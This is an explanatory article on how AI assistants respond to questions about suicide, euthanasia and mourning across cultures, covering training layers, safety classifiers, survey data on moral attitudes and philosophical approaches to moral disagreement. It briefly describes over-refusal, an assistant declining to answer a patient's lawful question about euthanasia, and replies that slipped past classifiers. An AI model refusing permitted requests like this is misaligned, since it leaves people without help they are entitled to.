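# How one AI assistant should respond to death and dying across cultures

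## How one assistant comes to answer questions about death worldwide

AI assistants are conversational products built on language models, which are programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and Claude, made by its competitor Anthropic, each use the same few models to answer people in many countries. People ask them about suicide, euthanasia, terminal illness and mourning, on which societies disagree. Whoever sets an assistant's behaviour has to decide how much its answers should differ between countries.

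Three invented messages show the difficulty. A student in Seoul writes, in Korean, that he is a burden to his parents and that their lives would be easier without him. A patient in Utrecht with advanced cancer asks how to request euthanasia, which in the Netherlands means a doctor lawfully ending a patient's life at the patient's request. A widow in Cairo writes that she still weeps every day, fourteen months after her husband died, and asks whether her grief is excessive.

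The assistant could send all three people the same reply, with a few kind sentences and the number of a crisis line. The student may need that, along with a direct question about whether he is thinking of killing himself. The patient asked about a legal medical procedure and would get no answer, which developers call over-refusal. The widow did not mention wanting to die, and a crisis line number might suggest to her that her mourning is an emergency. A calm account of procedures would suit the patient but would be a poor answer to the student. Sorting the messages by topic is also unreliable, because the assistant has only a few lines of text from each person. The patient may also be depressed, the widow may be hiding a wish to die, and the student may be worried mainly about tuition fees.

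### How many people are concerned

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Suicide worldwide in 2021* that 727,000 people died by suicide that year, the latest for which it has a worldwide estimate. Of these deaths, 56 per cent occurred before the age of 50 and 73 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. Suicide accounted for about one in every hundred deaths, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. WHO's *Suicide prevention* estimates that there are 20 attempts for each death, which would come to more than 14 million attempts a year.

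Poorer countries account for 73 per cent of suicide deaths, but this does not mean that a person there runs a higher risk. Most of the world's people live in those countries, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) notes in *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), and mental health services there remain limited. The share still matters to developers because an assistant that works well only for an English speaker with a clinic nearby would miss most of the people at risk.

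It is harder to establish how many of them talk to an assistant. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* reports that many people now turn to chatbots in suicidal crises, but gives no number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that October, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so the share amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave no new estimate of the share at risk. If the share held steady, the number would be about 1.35 million.

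These figures are rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the results considerably. For example, if 15 of 10,000 users write about suicidal plans, a detector that catches all 15 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will count about 25 people, which raises the reported share by two thirds.

Indirect language leads to undercounting instead. The 0.15 per cent of users covers only explicit indicators; OpenAI includes implicit ones in a separate count of messages, which came to 0.05 per cent. The student who calls himself a burden and says nothing more might well be missing from the count of users. OpenAI also didn't break its worldwide figures down by country or language, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether detection works as well in Korean as in English.

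### The layers that produce a reply

Several layers shape what each of the three correspondents reads, and different people add them at different times.

Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns the patterns that let it predict the next word. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists publicly available internet material among the company's sources. No one writes a position on euthanasia or mourning for the model at this stage. It learns from what people have written on those subjects, in whatever proportions the collected text contains, and some languages contribute far less than others.

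In the next stage, preference training, people judge which replies are better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they favour. Anthropic describes this as reinforcement learning that rewards Claude for appropriate answers. It determines what is appropriate from human feedback and from data it generates based on its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts on sensitive conversations. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers to mental health messages while others rated its models' responses.

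Those clinicians belong to a pool of nearly 300 who have practised in 60 countries, an average of about five per country. OpenAI does not say how they are distributed or in which languages they worked. When two experts judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary differences of clinical opinion and some may be cultural, but the published figure does not separate the two.

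The written rules, or model policy, set out for staff and the public what the developer is aiming at. OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, contains a small set of hard rules that neither users nor business customers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company uses the Model Spec to guide training and test the results, but concedes that its models do not yet fully follow it. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, or a model may apply a lesson to new situations in a way nobody intended. Anyone judging how an assistant behaves therefore has to test it as well as read the policy.

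A system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before a conversation starts. Developers can change it without retraining the model, so they usually use it for quick fixes. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, highlights a new fix of this kind, an instruction that Claude not tell someone that self-harm works or helps, even when the person says so first. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains for this and that the training is hard to get right. Such instructions also matter for the Dutch patient. One of Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude limits refusals to cases where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm".

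Outsiders can read only part of this layer. The blogger Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that Anthropic adds blocks of instructions to the published core, depending on which features are switched on, and that crucial portions remain unpublished. His evidence was partly the model's own description of its instructions. That is not proof, but it is consistent with the fact that some rules Claude follows do not appear on the public page.

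The remaining layers sit outside the model that writes the reply. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that scans the conversation for signs of risk. Anthropic's looks for possible suicidal thoughts and also flags fiction centred on suicide. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that breach its models' safety training, with stricter settings for minors and people who have not logged in, according to its post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In the same post, the company admitted that some replies had slipped past because the classifier rated them as less serious than they were. Making a classifier more sensitive increases the chance that the widow gets a crisis notice she doesn't need, but reduces the chance that it misses the student.

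When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, a crisis banner appears with ways to reach human help. The contacts come from ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a checked list of helplines in more than 170 countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further step, available since May 2026 to adults who opt in. A user can name a friend or relative, and if automated monitoring detects a serious concern, trained staff review the case and may alert that person.

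The model receives the system prompt and then the student's Korean sentences, and it replies as it was trained to. Meanwhile, the classifier scans the same sentences. If it flags them, he sees a banner with a Korean helpline, whatever the reply contains. If it treats "burden" as an ordinary complaint, no banner appears, and he has only the model's reply, which depends on how the model interpreted his words. One layer can therefore catch what another misses, but they can all fail together if the people who built them worked from similar examples.

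### Which layers can differ by country

The crisis banner differs most visibly between countries, showing the 988 line in the United States and Canada, the Samaritans in Britain and Life Link in Japan. A system prompt is nearly as easy to vary, since a developer can write one for each country without changing the model. Classifier settings could vary too, and OpenAI already varies them by age. The trained model is much harder to vary by country. OpenAI observes in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that few countries can build a leading model of their own, and it offers governments an adapted version of a global one.

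Until recently, ChatGPT's behavior varied little. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior" for all its users, and the exception it then described was for people under 18. Some national differences are small and set by law, such as the minimum age for a trusted contact, which is 19 in South Korea and 18 elsewhere. Larger differences may follow. OpenAI has piloted a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to local curricula, and Abdullahi's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports talks about a version for the United Arab Emirates.

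OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits such localization, the practice of changing an assistant's behaviour for a country, language or community beyond translating its words. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization may not override any rule above the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the law. OpenAI adds that a local version may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and that where the law forces an omission, the reply will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The legal exception could matter a good deal for questions about death, since a government that banned information about assisted dying might oblige the assistant to replace its answer to the patient's question with a notice of omission.

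Unplanned differences also arise. The same model, under the same instructions, may handle a message worse in a language that made up little of its training text, so a developer can apply the same rules worldwide and still protect users unequally.

### What the assistant can know about the person

The model works from what appears in the current interaction and, as OpenAI puts it, "rarely knows the user's full situation", intent or surroundings. The user's language is the plainest clue, while location is less certain. OpenAI estimates a device's general area from its internet address and obtains a precise position only if the user chooses to share it. ChatGPT can also remember details from earlier chats if the user allows this. A model doesn't necessarily receive everything the company collects, and products differ in what they pass on. DuckDuckGo, a search company that offers access to other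 developers' models, passes on the date, time zone and preferred units of measurement, and adds the user's city only if the user turns that setting on.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT moves people into a version for teenagers if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

Even with all this, the assistant does not know a person's culture. If the Korean student were in Toronto, his language would suggest one country and his internet address another. He would need a Canadian helpline and a reader who understands what "burden" can mean in Korean. A person writing in Dutch may live in Belgium, which has its own euthanasia law. The widow writing in Arabic may be Muslim or Christian, devout or not. The assistant also cannot see whether someone is reading over her shoulder, what a doctor has told the patient, or whether the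 student has already made a plan. Asking is often the only way to find out, but a frightened person may not want to answer questions.

### Differences in values, in law and in expression

People can mean several things when they say that cultures differ about death, and an assistant that confuses these meanings will make predictable mistakes.

People with different values disagree about what is right. Two neighbours in Utrecht live under the same euthanasia law but may disagree completely about whether anyone should use it, and two sisters in Cairo may disagree about whether long weeping honours a dead husband or shows too little trust in God. In such cases, the assistant has reason to find out what the person asking believes and to avoid presenting one society's view as neutral.

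Laws on death and dying differ between countries, so the correct answer to the patient's question in the Netherlands would be wrong in most other places. Some states treat attempted suicide as a crime, which adds fear and stigma to survivors' distress, according to IASP's *World Suicide Prevention Day Facts Figures 2025* (2025). A law is weak evidence of what any one citizen believes. An assistant mistakes a legal fact for a moral one if it infers from a Dutch address that someone approves of euthanasia, or if it treats a person's wish to die as less worrying because their country allows assisted dying.

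Clinicians use the term "idiom of distress" for a culturally shared way of expressing suffering, in words or conduct, that an outsider may misread. The student's word "burden" could express conventional guilt about what his parents spend on him, or it could be the closest he will come to disclosing a suicide plan. According to WHO, the link between suicide and mental illness is well established in high-income countries, but many suicides happen impulsively in moments of crisis. A system built to recognise the vocabulary of depression could therefore miss a young man in debt who has never used it. If he is in danger, he needs the same protection as someone who says so outright, even though his danger is harder to recognise.

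With the widow, the assistant could make the opposite mistake. If the people around her consider it proper to mourn openly for more than a year, her daily tears may not be a sign of illness, and a reply that calls them a symptom would treat a difference in values as a medical problem. But the assistant would be just as careless if it assumed that custom explains everything and never asked how she is sleeping or whether she wants to go on living.

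These differences affect one another. Someone who lives where the police may investigate a suicide attempt has good reason never to type the word "suicide", and a classifier trained on more explicit messages may miss theirs.

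## How far societies disagree about suicide and euthanasia, and how well models know it

The World Values Survey is the largest source of evidence on how far societies disagree about suicide and euthanasia. Researchers have run it in waves since 1981, and it covers 120 countries. In face-to-face interviews, respondents rate each action on a list from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The list includes suicide and euthanasia, along with divorce, bribery and cheating on taxes. The European Values Study includes many of the same questions, so researchers often combine data from the two.

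King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries, using survey answers from 2017 to 2022. It counts answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable", 4 to 7 as "maybe justifiable" and 1 to 3 as "not justifiable". The table shows how many people in eight of those countries rated each act justifiable.

| Country and year | Euthanasia | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2018 | 1% | under 1% |
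| Nigeria, 2017–18 | 2% | 2% |
| South Korea, 2017–18 | 12% | 1% |
| Brazil, 2018 | 14% | 5% |
| China, 2018 | 20% | 3% |
| United States, 2017 | 30% | 9% |
| Japan, 2019 | 37% | 5% |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | 47% | 18% |

Societies disagree far more about euthanasia than about suicide. Of the 24 countries, Germany had the highest share of people who considered euthanasia justifiable, at 55 per cent. For suicide, the highest share was 19 per cent, in France.

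Region does not reliably predict these opinions. Only 6 per cent of Greeks called euthanasia justifiable, the same share as in Indonesia, and the Japanese were more willing than Americans to justify it. A country's view of euthanasia also does not determine its view of suicide. Italians were about twice as likely as Filipinos to call euthanasia justifiable (33 against 16 per cent) but slightly less likely to call suicide justifiable (9 against 11 per cent).

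Opinions have also changed at different speeds. In Great Britain, the share who considered euthanasia justifiable rose from 20 per cent in 1981 to 47 per cent in 2022. For suicide, it rose from 6 to 19 per cent, with six points of that rise coming in the last four years of the period. German opinion on euthanasia barely changed for decades, and approval was 26 per cent in 2008, but it had passed 50 per cent by 2017. In the United States and Canada, approval of euthanasia is about the same as it was in 2000.

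Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) has more recent data on moral opinion in 25 countries, but its nine topics don't include suicide or euthanasia. Its results on divorce show how much a country's views can change in about a decade, in either direction. The share of Kenyans who called divorce wrong fell from 59 per cent in 2013 to 30 per cent in 2025, while the share of Indians rose from 53 to 65 per cent.

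The age of the figures in the table therefore matters, and the American ones date from 2017. Researchers began an eighth wave of the World Values Survey in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) already gives results for 1,200 Greeks surveyed in spring 2025, but comparing them with other countries has to wait for those countries' results.

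### What a national average hides

A country can have an average view that nobody in it holds. If everyone in one invented country answers 3 to the question about euthanasia, the average is 3. If 78 per cent of people in another answer 1, rejecting euthanasia completely, and 22 per cent answer 10, accepting it without reservation, the average is 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 10, or 2.98. An assistant that knew only the averages would expect mild opposition in both countries, and would be wrong about everyone in the second. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average, distinguishes the two countries because it is 0 in the first and 3.7 in the second.

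American opinion on suicide is closer to the second country than one might expect. The 2017 answers in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of survey data, average 3.3, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Only about 10 per cent of the 2,596 respondents chose 3, while four times as many chose 1 and 16 per cent chose 5. (These are raw counts, not adjusted to match the make-up of the population.) Nine per cent called suicide justifiable, but that figure is misleading on its own because nearly a third of respondents placed themselves between 4 and 7.

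Americans are split almost evenly on euthanasia. In the raw counts from IHSN, 30 per cent chose 1 to 3 on the ten-point scale, 39 per cent chose 4 to 7 and 30 per cent chose 8 to 10. The average is about 5.4, but most people's answers were not close to it.

Averages can also obscure change over time. In Croatia, average acceptance of euthanasia rose from 3.82 in 1999 to 4.37 in 2017, according to *Attitudes about withholding or withdrawing life-prolonging treatment, euthanasia, assisted suicide*. Opinion in 2017 was more divided than this apparent slow softening of mild opposition suggests. About 43 per cent of Croatians still thought that nothing could justify euthanasia. If all of them answered 1, everyone else must have averaged about 6.9, well on the accepting side of the scale.

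Nationality is the best guide to a person's view of euthanasia in places where nearly everyone agrees, which mainly means places where nearly everyone rejects it. *Trust increases euthanasia acceptance*, an analysis of an earlier round of the European Values Study, reports an average acceptance score of 4.50 across all respondents, with a standard deviation of 3.22. Danes were the most accepting, with an average of 6.79 and a standard deviation of 2.84. Learning that a person is Danish should therefore raise one's guess by more than two points, but it hardly narrows the range of likely answers. In Kosovo, the least accepting place in the study, the average was 1.52 and the standard deviation was 1.67, about half the overall figure.

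Views on euthanasia can differ more between religious and non-religious people in one country than between countries. In the United Kingdom, King's College London found that 35 per cent of religious people and 56 per cent of non-religious people considered euthanasia justifiable. That 21-point gap is wider than the 17-point gap between the United Kingdom and the United States. Age made less difference, with the share ranging from 41 to 52 per cent across age groups. People aged 25 to 34 were about as reluctant to consider euthanasia justifiable as those over 65.

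Young Britons were more accepting of suicide than older ones, which was not the pattern for euthanasia. Thirty per cent of those aged 18 to 24 considered suicide justifiable, against 12 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The young group contained only 199 people, and the researchers warn that a single survey may not indicate a trend. Religion mattered here too, with 13 per cent of religious people and 23 per cent of others calling suicide justifiable. An assistant that assumed young Britons were more permissive about death in general would be wrong about euthanasia.

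### What people's answers leave out

The World Values Survey question on euthanasia does not cover whether people would want it for themselves or their families. Someone can think euthanasia justifiable but never want it, or want it for herself but dread it for her child. The question also describes euthanasia as "terminating the life of the incurably sick" without mentioning whether the patient asked to die, so one respondent may be judging a doctor who grants a request and another a doctor who acts without one.

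Small changes in how a survey describes euthanasia can change people's answers. The Croatian researchers also ran their own survey, which described euthanasia without naming it. Respondents agreed more readily when the patient and the family both asked for it than when the patient asked alone. The researchers note that the wording also differed in other ways, so the family's request may not explain the whole difference.

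Some Austrian surveys come closer to actual decisions. Stronegger, Burkert and colleagues asked 1,000 people about euthanasia both in the abstract and in a described situation (*Factors associated with the rejection of active euthanasia*, 2013). Stolz, Burkert and colleagues presented 1,971 people with a general description and with the case of a terminally ill cancer patient aged 79 (*Determinants of Public Attitudes towards Euthanasia in Adults*, 2015). Such cases make the question more concrete, but approving of a stranger's choice is still different from making the decision that the patient in Utrecht faces.

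The choice of question can even change whether a majority appears to support euthanasia. In 2018, 33 per cent of Italians placed euthanasia between 8 and 10 on the scale. In 2026, 70 per cent supported it in a poll by the Italian institute Eurispes, according to Christian Daily's *Majority of Italians support euthanasia and assisted suicide, report says* (2026). Opinion may have shifted, but the two figures also measure different things. Someone who answers 6 because they think euthanasia is sometimes right would count as "maybe" in the first survey and could easily say yes in the second. An assistant that quoted either figure without explaining what people were asked would mislead the user.

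Stigma affects the answers too. According to World Values Survey documentation, most interviews in the latest complete wave were face to face, but Japanese and Australian respondents answered online or by post, and Americans online or by phone. A woman in Cairo with an interviewer in her living room has more reason to give the respectable answer than a man in Osaka who fills in a form alone. This could account for some of the 36-point gap between Egypt and Japan on euthanasia, though probably not most of it. National teams need to translate the questionnaire only into languages spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population, so members of smaller language communities may have to discuss suicide with a stranger in their second language.

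Approval of suicide can also be a warning sign. *Suicidal tendencies and attitude towards freedom to choose suicide among Lithuanian schoolchildren* reports three surveys of pupils aged 11, 13 and 15. The share who believed people have a right to decide whether to live or to end their lives rose from 36.3 per cent in 1994 to 62.5 per cent in 2002. In all three surveys, pupils who approved of this freedom were more likely to have suicidal thoughts. The surveys don't show whether the belief encouraged the thoughts or the thoughts made the belief attractive. Either way, an assistant that attributed a teenager's approval to his culture might miss that he was having suicidal thoughts.

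### How closely models match the surveys

A model may get a country's opinion wrong even where the survey evidence is clear. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of opposite sentences. For example, one sentence would say that euthanasia is always justifiable in Egypt, and the other that it is never justifiable there. The researchers took the logarithm of the probability the model gave each sentence and subtracted one from the other. They repeated this with other opposites, such as "ethical" and "unethical", and averaged the differences. For comparison, they converted World Values Survey averages from 55 countries to a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable).

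Across 19 topics, people's survey answers leaned towards disapproval, averaging −0.58, while the five models' averages leaned towards approval, ranging from 0.10 to 0.47. The models also understated the differences between countries. Euthanasia was the third most divisive topic in the survey, after sex before marriage and homosexuality, with a variance between countries of 0.126. In BLOOM, a model trained on 46 human languages, the variance was 0.006. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the models gave a homogenised picture of the world's morals and "a rather liberal view". They found no convincing evidence that multilingual models did better than English-only ones.

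This is weak evidence about any current assistant. The models had between 125 million and 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and one family, GPT-2, dates from 2019. The method has trouble separating opinion from habits of language. A small model may assign "right" a higher probability than "wrong" partly because people write "right" more often. The size of the liberal lean also depends on how researchers convert differences in probability into scores comparable with survey answers.

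A second study by the same group, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), tested about 20 models, including larger and newer ones such as GPT-4o, released in 2024. The researchers could not read the probabilities inside OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a score between −1 and +1. They then calculated the correlation between each model's scores and the survey's. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the model tends to rank things in the opposite order to the survey.

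GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on a 2013 Pew survey, which included neither suicide nor euthanasia. The older GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on the World Values Survey, at 0.54. Larger models did not always score higher. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored −0.33, while Google's Gemma, with 9 billion, scored 0.44.

Even 0.50 may overstate how well GPT-4o's answers reflect differences between countries. The scores cover multiple topics as well as multiple countries, and people almost everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. A model with only that general information, and none about any particular country, would still get a positive correlation.

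Averaged over all the models, the typical error on suicide was 0.92, or about four points on the original ten-point scale. Only political violence had a larger error. A likely reason is that most countries' averages on suicide are near the bottom of the scale, so a model that gives answers closer to the middle makes a large error.

Euthanasia was among the easiest topics for the models, with an error of 0.38, but on average they did no better than a guess that ignored nationality. Giving every country the worldwide average would produce a typical error no larger than the standard deviation between countries, which is the square root of 0.126, or about 0.36. The 0.38 figure is an average that includes many old models, and the best ones may well have done better.

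The survey scores in both studies are themselves flawed, because the researchers entered a missing answer as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Declining to answer therefore counted as stronger disapproval than "never justifiable". If a fifth of a country's respondents declined and the rest averaged 3, the country's score would fall to 2.4. People are most likely to decline where a subject is taboo. The effect is negligible for the American answers on suicide, because only 34 people declined.

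The way researchers question a model also affects its answers. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which changing the prompt, or the method of extracting the answer, changed the opinion a model seemed to hold. GPT-4o produced numbers on request, while the open models' scores came from probabilities, so nobody can confidently rank GPT-4o against the open models.

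### Newer models and the language of the question

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models to rate moral dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The models included versions of Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, as well as the older GPT-4o. The dilemmas covered matters such as bribery, tax evasion and whistleblowing, but not suicide or euthanasia. Powdthavee reasoned that people who live with corrupt officials write about bribery differently from people who do not, and that a model might pick up the difference from their language.

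The dilemmas in the first experiment stated the problem explicitly, for instance by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. The 48,128 ratings did not support the idea. Answers did not differ more between languages on these dilemmas than on private ones, such as deceiving a friend, and the differences did not vary with the quality of the countries' institutions.

The second experiment did not state the institutions' failings. Ratings then varied more between languages than they did for private dilemmas, but not significantly more than with explicit wording, which was the main comparison Powdthavee had planned. A link with the quality of institutions appeared only after Powdthavee dropped Chinese from the analysis, which was not part of the original plan. The proposed explanation is that explicit wording triggers the uniform answers models learn in preference training,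 while vaguer wording allows differences between languages to appear.

That explanation needs more evidence, and a result about bribery may not hold for suicide. Even so, it is a reason to doubt tests that translate the word "suicide" into nine languages and compare an assistant's replies. The replies could match on such a test but differ when the student in Seoul writes only that he is a burden. Differences between languages in how models judge mental health need separate tests.

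Powdthavee also cites a finding by Haslett and colleagues that leading models, including Chinese ones, gave moral answers in Mandarin that were closer to Western opinion than to Chinese opinion. Telling the model to answer as a Chinese person made only a small difference. This more directly suggests that the liberal, Western lean Mohammadi's group measured in small models has persisted in later ones, although its strength on questions about death is uncertain.

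GPT-4o is several generations behind the models that most people use in late 2026, so its correlation of 0.50 should not be assumed to apply to them. A developer can easily repeat the comparison on a current model. A better version would use only the suicide and euthanasia questions, leave out missing answers, and score the model on whether it gets the differences between countries right. It would also have the model estimate how many people choose each answer, because an average alone would not show that Americans are split three ways on euthanasia.

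### Guessing a user's values from nationality

If an assistant infers from an IP address that a user is American and tailors its answer about euthanasia to American opinion, its best single guess is that the user holds a view somewhere in the middle. On the 2017 figures, that guess would be wrong about 61 per cent of the time, even if the assistant knew the survey results exactly. It will do worse if its picture of American opinion is inaccurate or the user is visiting from Brazil.

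The guess looks much safer in Egypt, where only 1 per cent of people called euthanasia justifiable, but it could be wrong more often than that, because the people who ask an assistant about euthanasia are not a random sample of Egyptians. If those who accept it were 20 times as likely to ask as everyone else (an invented figure), they would make up about one in six of the people asking, and an assistant that relied on the national figure would misjudge all of them. A wrong guess may also harm them most, because someone who disagrees with almost everyone around them may have nobody else to ask.

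In most cases, the assistant also doesn't need to guess. The patient in Utrecht asked how to make a request, and the assistant can explain the procedure without guessing whether he approves of euthanasia in principle. If his values matter to the answer, for instance because he wants help thinking through the decision, the assistant can ask about them.

National figures are more useful when the question is about other people. A nurse in Lagos whose father is dying might ask the assistant how her relatives would react if she mentioned euthanasia. Only 2 per cent of Nigerians call it justifiable, which is relevant to her question, although her relatives may not be typical either. She can say what she believes, and the assistant has no reason to assume that she agrees with them.

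The figures are even less useful for the student in Seoul. Only 1 per cent of South Koreans called suicide justifiable, which might be one reason he writes about being a burden and avoids the word "suicide". The low figure does not make him less likely to be in danger, and the assistant still has to find out whether he is.

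## Deciding which rules hold everywhere and which vary

Even if an assistant cannot infer a user's values from her nationality, its developer still has to decide what it will tell her. Suppose a user writes only "Is suicide shameful?" She may be a student writing an essay. Her brother may have killed himself last week, and her aunts may be refusing to attend the funeral. Or she may be planning to kill herself and wondering what people will call her afterwards. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed several views of how an assistant should treat people who disagree about morals, and these lead to different replies.

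### One standard, based on human rights

Supporters of a single standard point out that a person about to kill herself is in the same danger wherever she lives. An assistant that protects her less in one country because of her neighbours' beliefs treats her life as worth less there. A developer also needs some authority besides its employees' opinions, and it can appeal to human rights. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, and Article 3 gives everyone a right to life. A single standard is also easier to check, because a reply that fails in English also fails in Korean.

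By this standard, the assistant would tell the user that suicide is not shameful and that people who suffer keep their dignity. That would comfort the bereaved sister and probably help the woman at risk. But the Declaration takes no position on shame, so the developer would have to add another basis for that answer, such as a medical view of suicide. Human rights also give limited guidance on euthanasia, because opponents appeal to the right to life and supporters to the right to decide about one's own body.

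The American Anthropological Association objected in 1947, during drafting, that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The drafters included Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, which weakens the objection, but much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Most countries that became independent later have since joined binding human rights treaties. This is real evidence that their governments agree, though it does not prove that their citizens do.

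### Following local norms

A few American companies write the rules for assistants that hundreds of millions of people use in other countries, and users in Cairo or Seoul did not elect those companies. People who favour deferring to local norms think that a company has no business correcting its users' morals. They can also argue, on practical grounds, that the user has to go on living with her aunts, and that advice that ignores what her aunts believe may leave her worse off.

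Under strict deference, the assistant would tell her that suicide is shameful if most people around her think so. If she is at risk, that would confirm her fear and give her another reason to hide her thoughts. The answer would also rest on poor evidence. The World Values Survey measures whether people think suicide is justifiable, not whether they think it is shameful, and someone can believe that suicide is never justifiable but feel only pity for a person who dies that way. The developer would also have to choose whose norm counts, since the norms of her country, her mosque and her parents may all differ from those of her aunts.

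The case for the assistant deferring to local custom is stronger for manners than for judgments about right and wrong. Custom is a good guide to how formally the assistant should address the user, how directly it should name a death, and whether a suggestion to speak to an imam would be welcome or strange.

### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and moral beliefs could live under the same political principles. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the principles for reasons based on its own beliefs. He distinguished this from a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to win. Groups in an overlapping consensus would keep to the principles even if they became the most powerful group.

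Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers have to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and do not have to discover the true morality. He considered human rights a promising candidate because thinkers from African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions have defended them on their own terms.

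A Catholic, a Muslim and a secular psychiatrist may disagree about whether suicide is a sin, but all three can agree that people should not humiliate someone in despair and should help her stay alive. If a user asks whether suicide is a sin, an assistant that followed this consensus could tell her that people disagree, that having suicidal thoughts is no reason for shame, and that it would like to know what made her ask.

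Gabriel also discussed Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold. Someone who might turn out to be the student, the bereaved sister or the woman at risk would probably accept that reply, because its question wastes only a few seconds of the student's time and the woman at risk could die if nobody asks it.

Rawls designed the overlapping consensus for citizens of a constitutional democracy, who share courts and elections, and he limited it to "reasonable" beliefs. An assistant's users share no such institutions, and the developer would decide which beliefs are reasonable. Some people also sincerely believe that shame keeps others from killing themselves, and they might reject a rule against shaming. That belief is partly a claim about facts, so evidence can count against it. IASP reports that criminal penalties for attempted suicide add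 fear and stigma to survivors' distress. This is some evidence against the belief, although it does not show how shame affects the number of deaths.

### Showing the range, adapting or matching a population

Some researchers would rather design models to accommodate disagreement than look for principles everyone accepts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines several ways to do this.

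A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme.) Such a model would explain why some traditions consider suicide shameful and others consider it a tragedy or an illness. This would serve the student well, but it would confirm to the woman at risk that many people would despise her.

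Steerable pluralism means that a model can answer faithfully from a perspective someone chooses. If the user is Catholic and asks what her Church teaches, the assistant could report that the Catechism calls suicide gravely wrong, but also teaches that anguish or psychological disturbance can reduce responsibility, and that the Church prays for people who have taken their own lives. This teaching may be kinder than her Catholic neighbours' opinion. The danger is that a user could steer the assistant into agreeing that her death would be honourable.

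In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 70 per cent of people in a country called suicide shameful, the model would say so to seven in ten users who asked. This would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but a woman asking about her brother would not want a reply drawn at random from her compatriots. Sorensen's group also found that preference training tended to make models worse at reproducing the spread of human answers, so a developer should not expect a consumer assistant to simulate a population well.

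Each of these methods works for some questions but not others. A developer can have the assistant show the range of views when a user asks about a public controversy, adapt to her perspective when she has chosen one, and use population figures only for questions about populations. None of these methods protects a person in danger, so the developer also needs rules that apply regardless of perspective.

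### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the rules around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the chain of command had not fundamentally changed and that the red-line principles, OpenAI's most general commitments, had not changed at all.

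Every rule has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. The table lists the levels, with examples from the October 2025 version.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody within a conversation | The model does not act as an enforcer of laws or morality |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that differ by product or by the user's age |
| Developer | The business building on the model | A recipe app keeps to cooking |
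| User | A business or user, by explicit instruction | The model is truthful and takes an objective view |
| Guideline | A business or user, explicitly or through context | The model avoids swearing |

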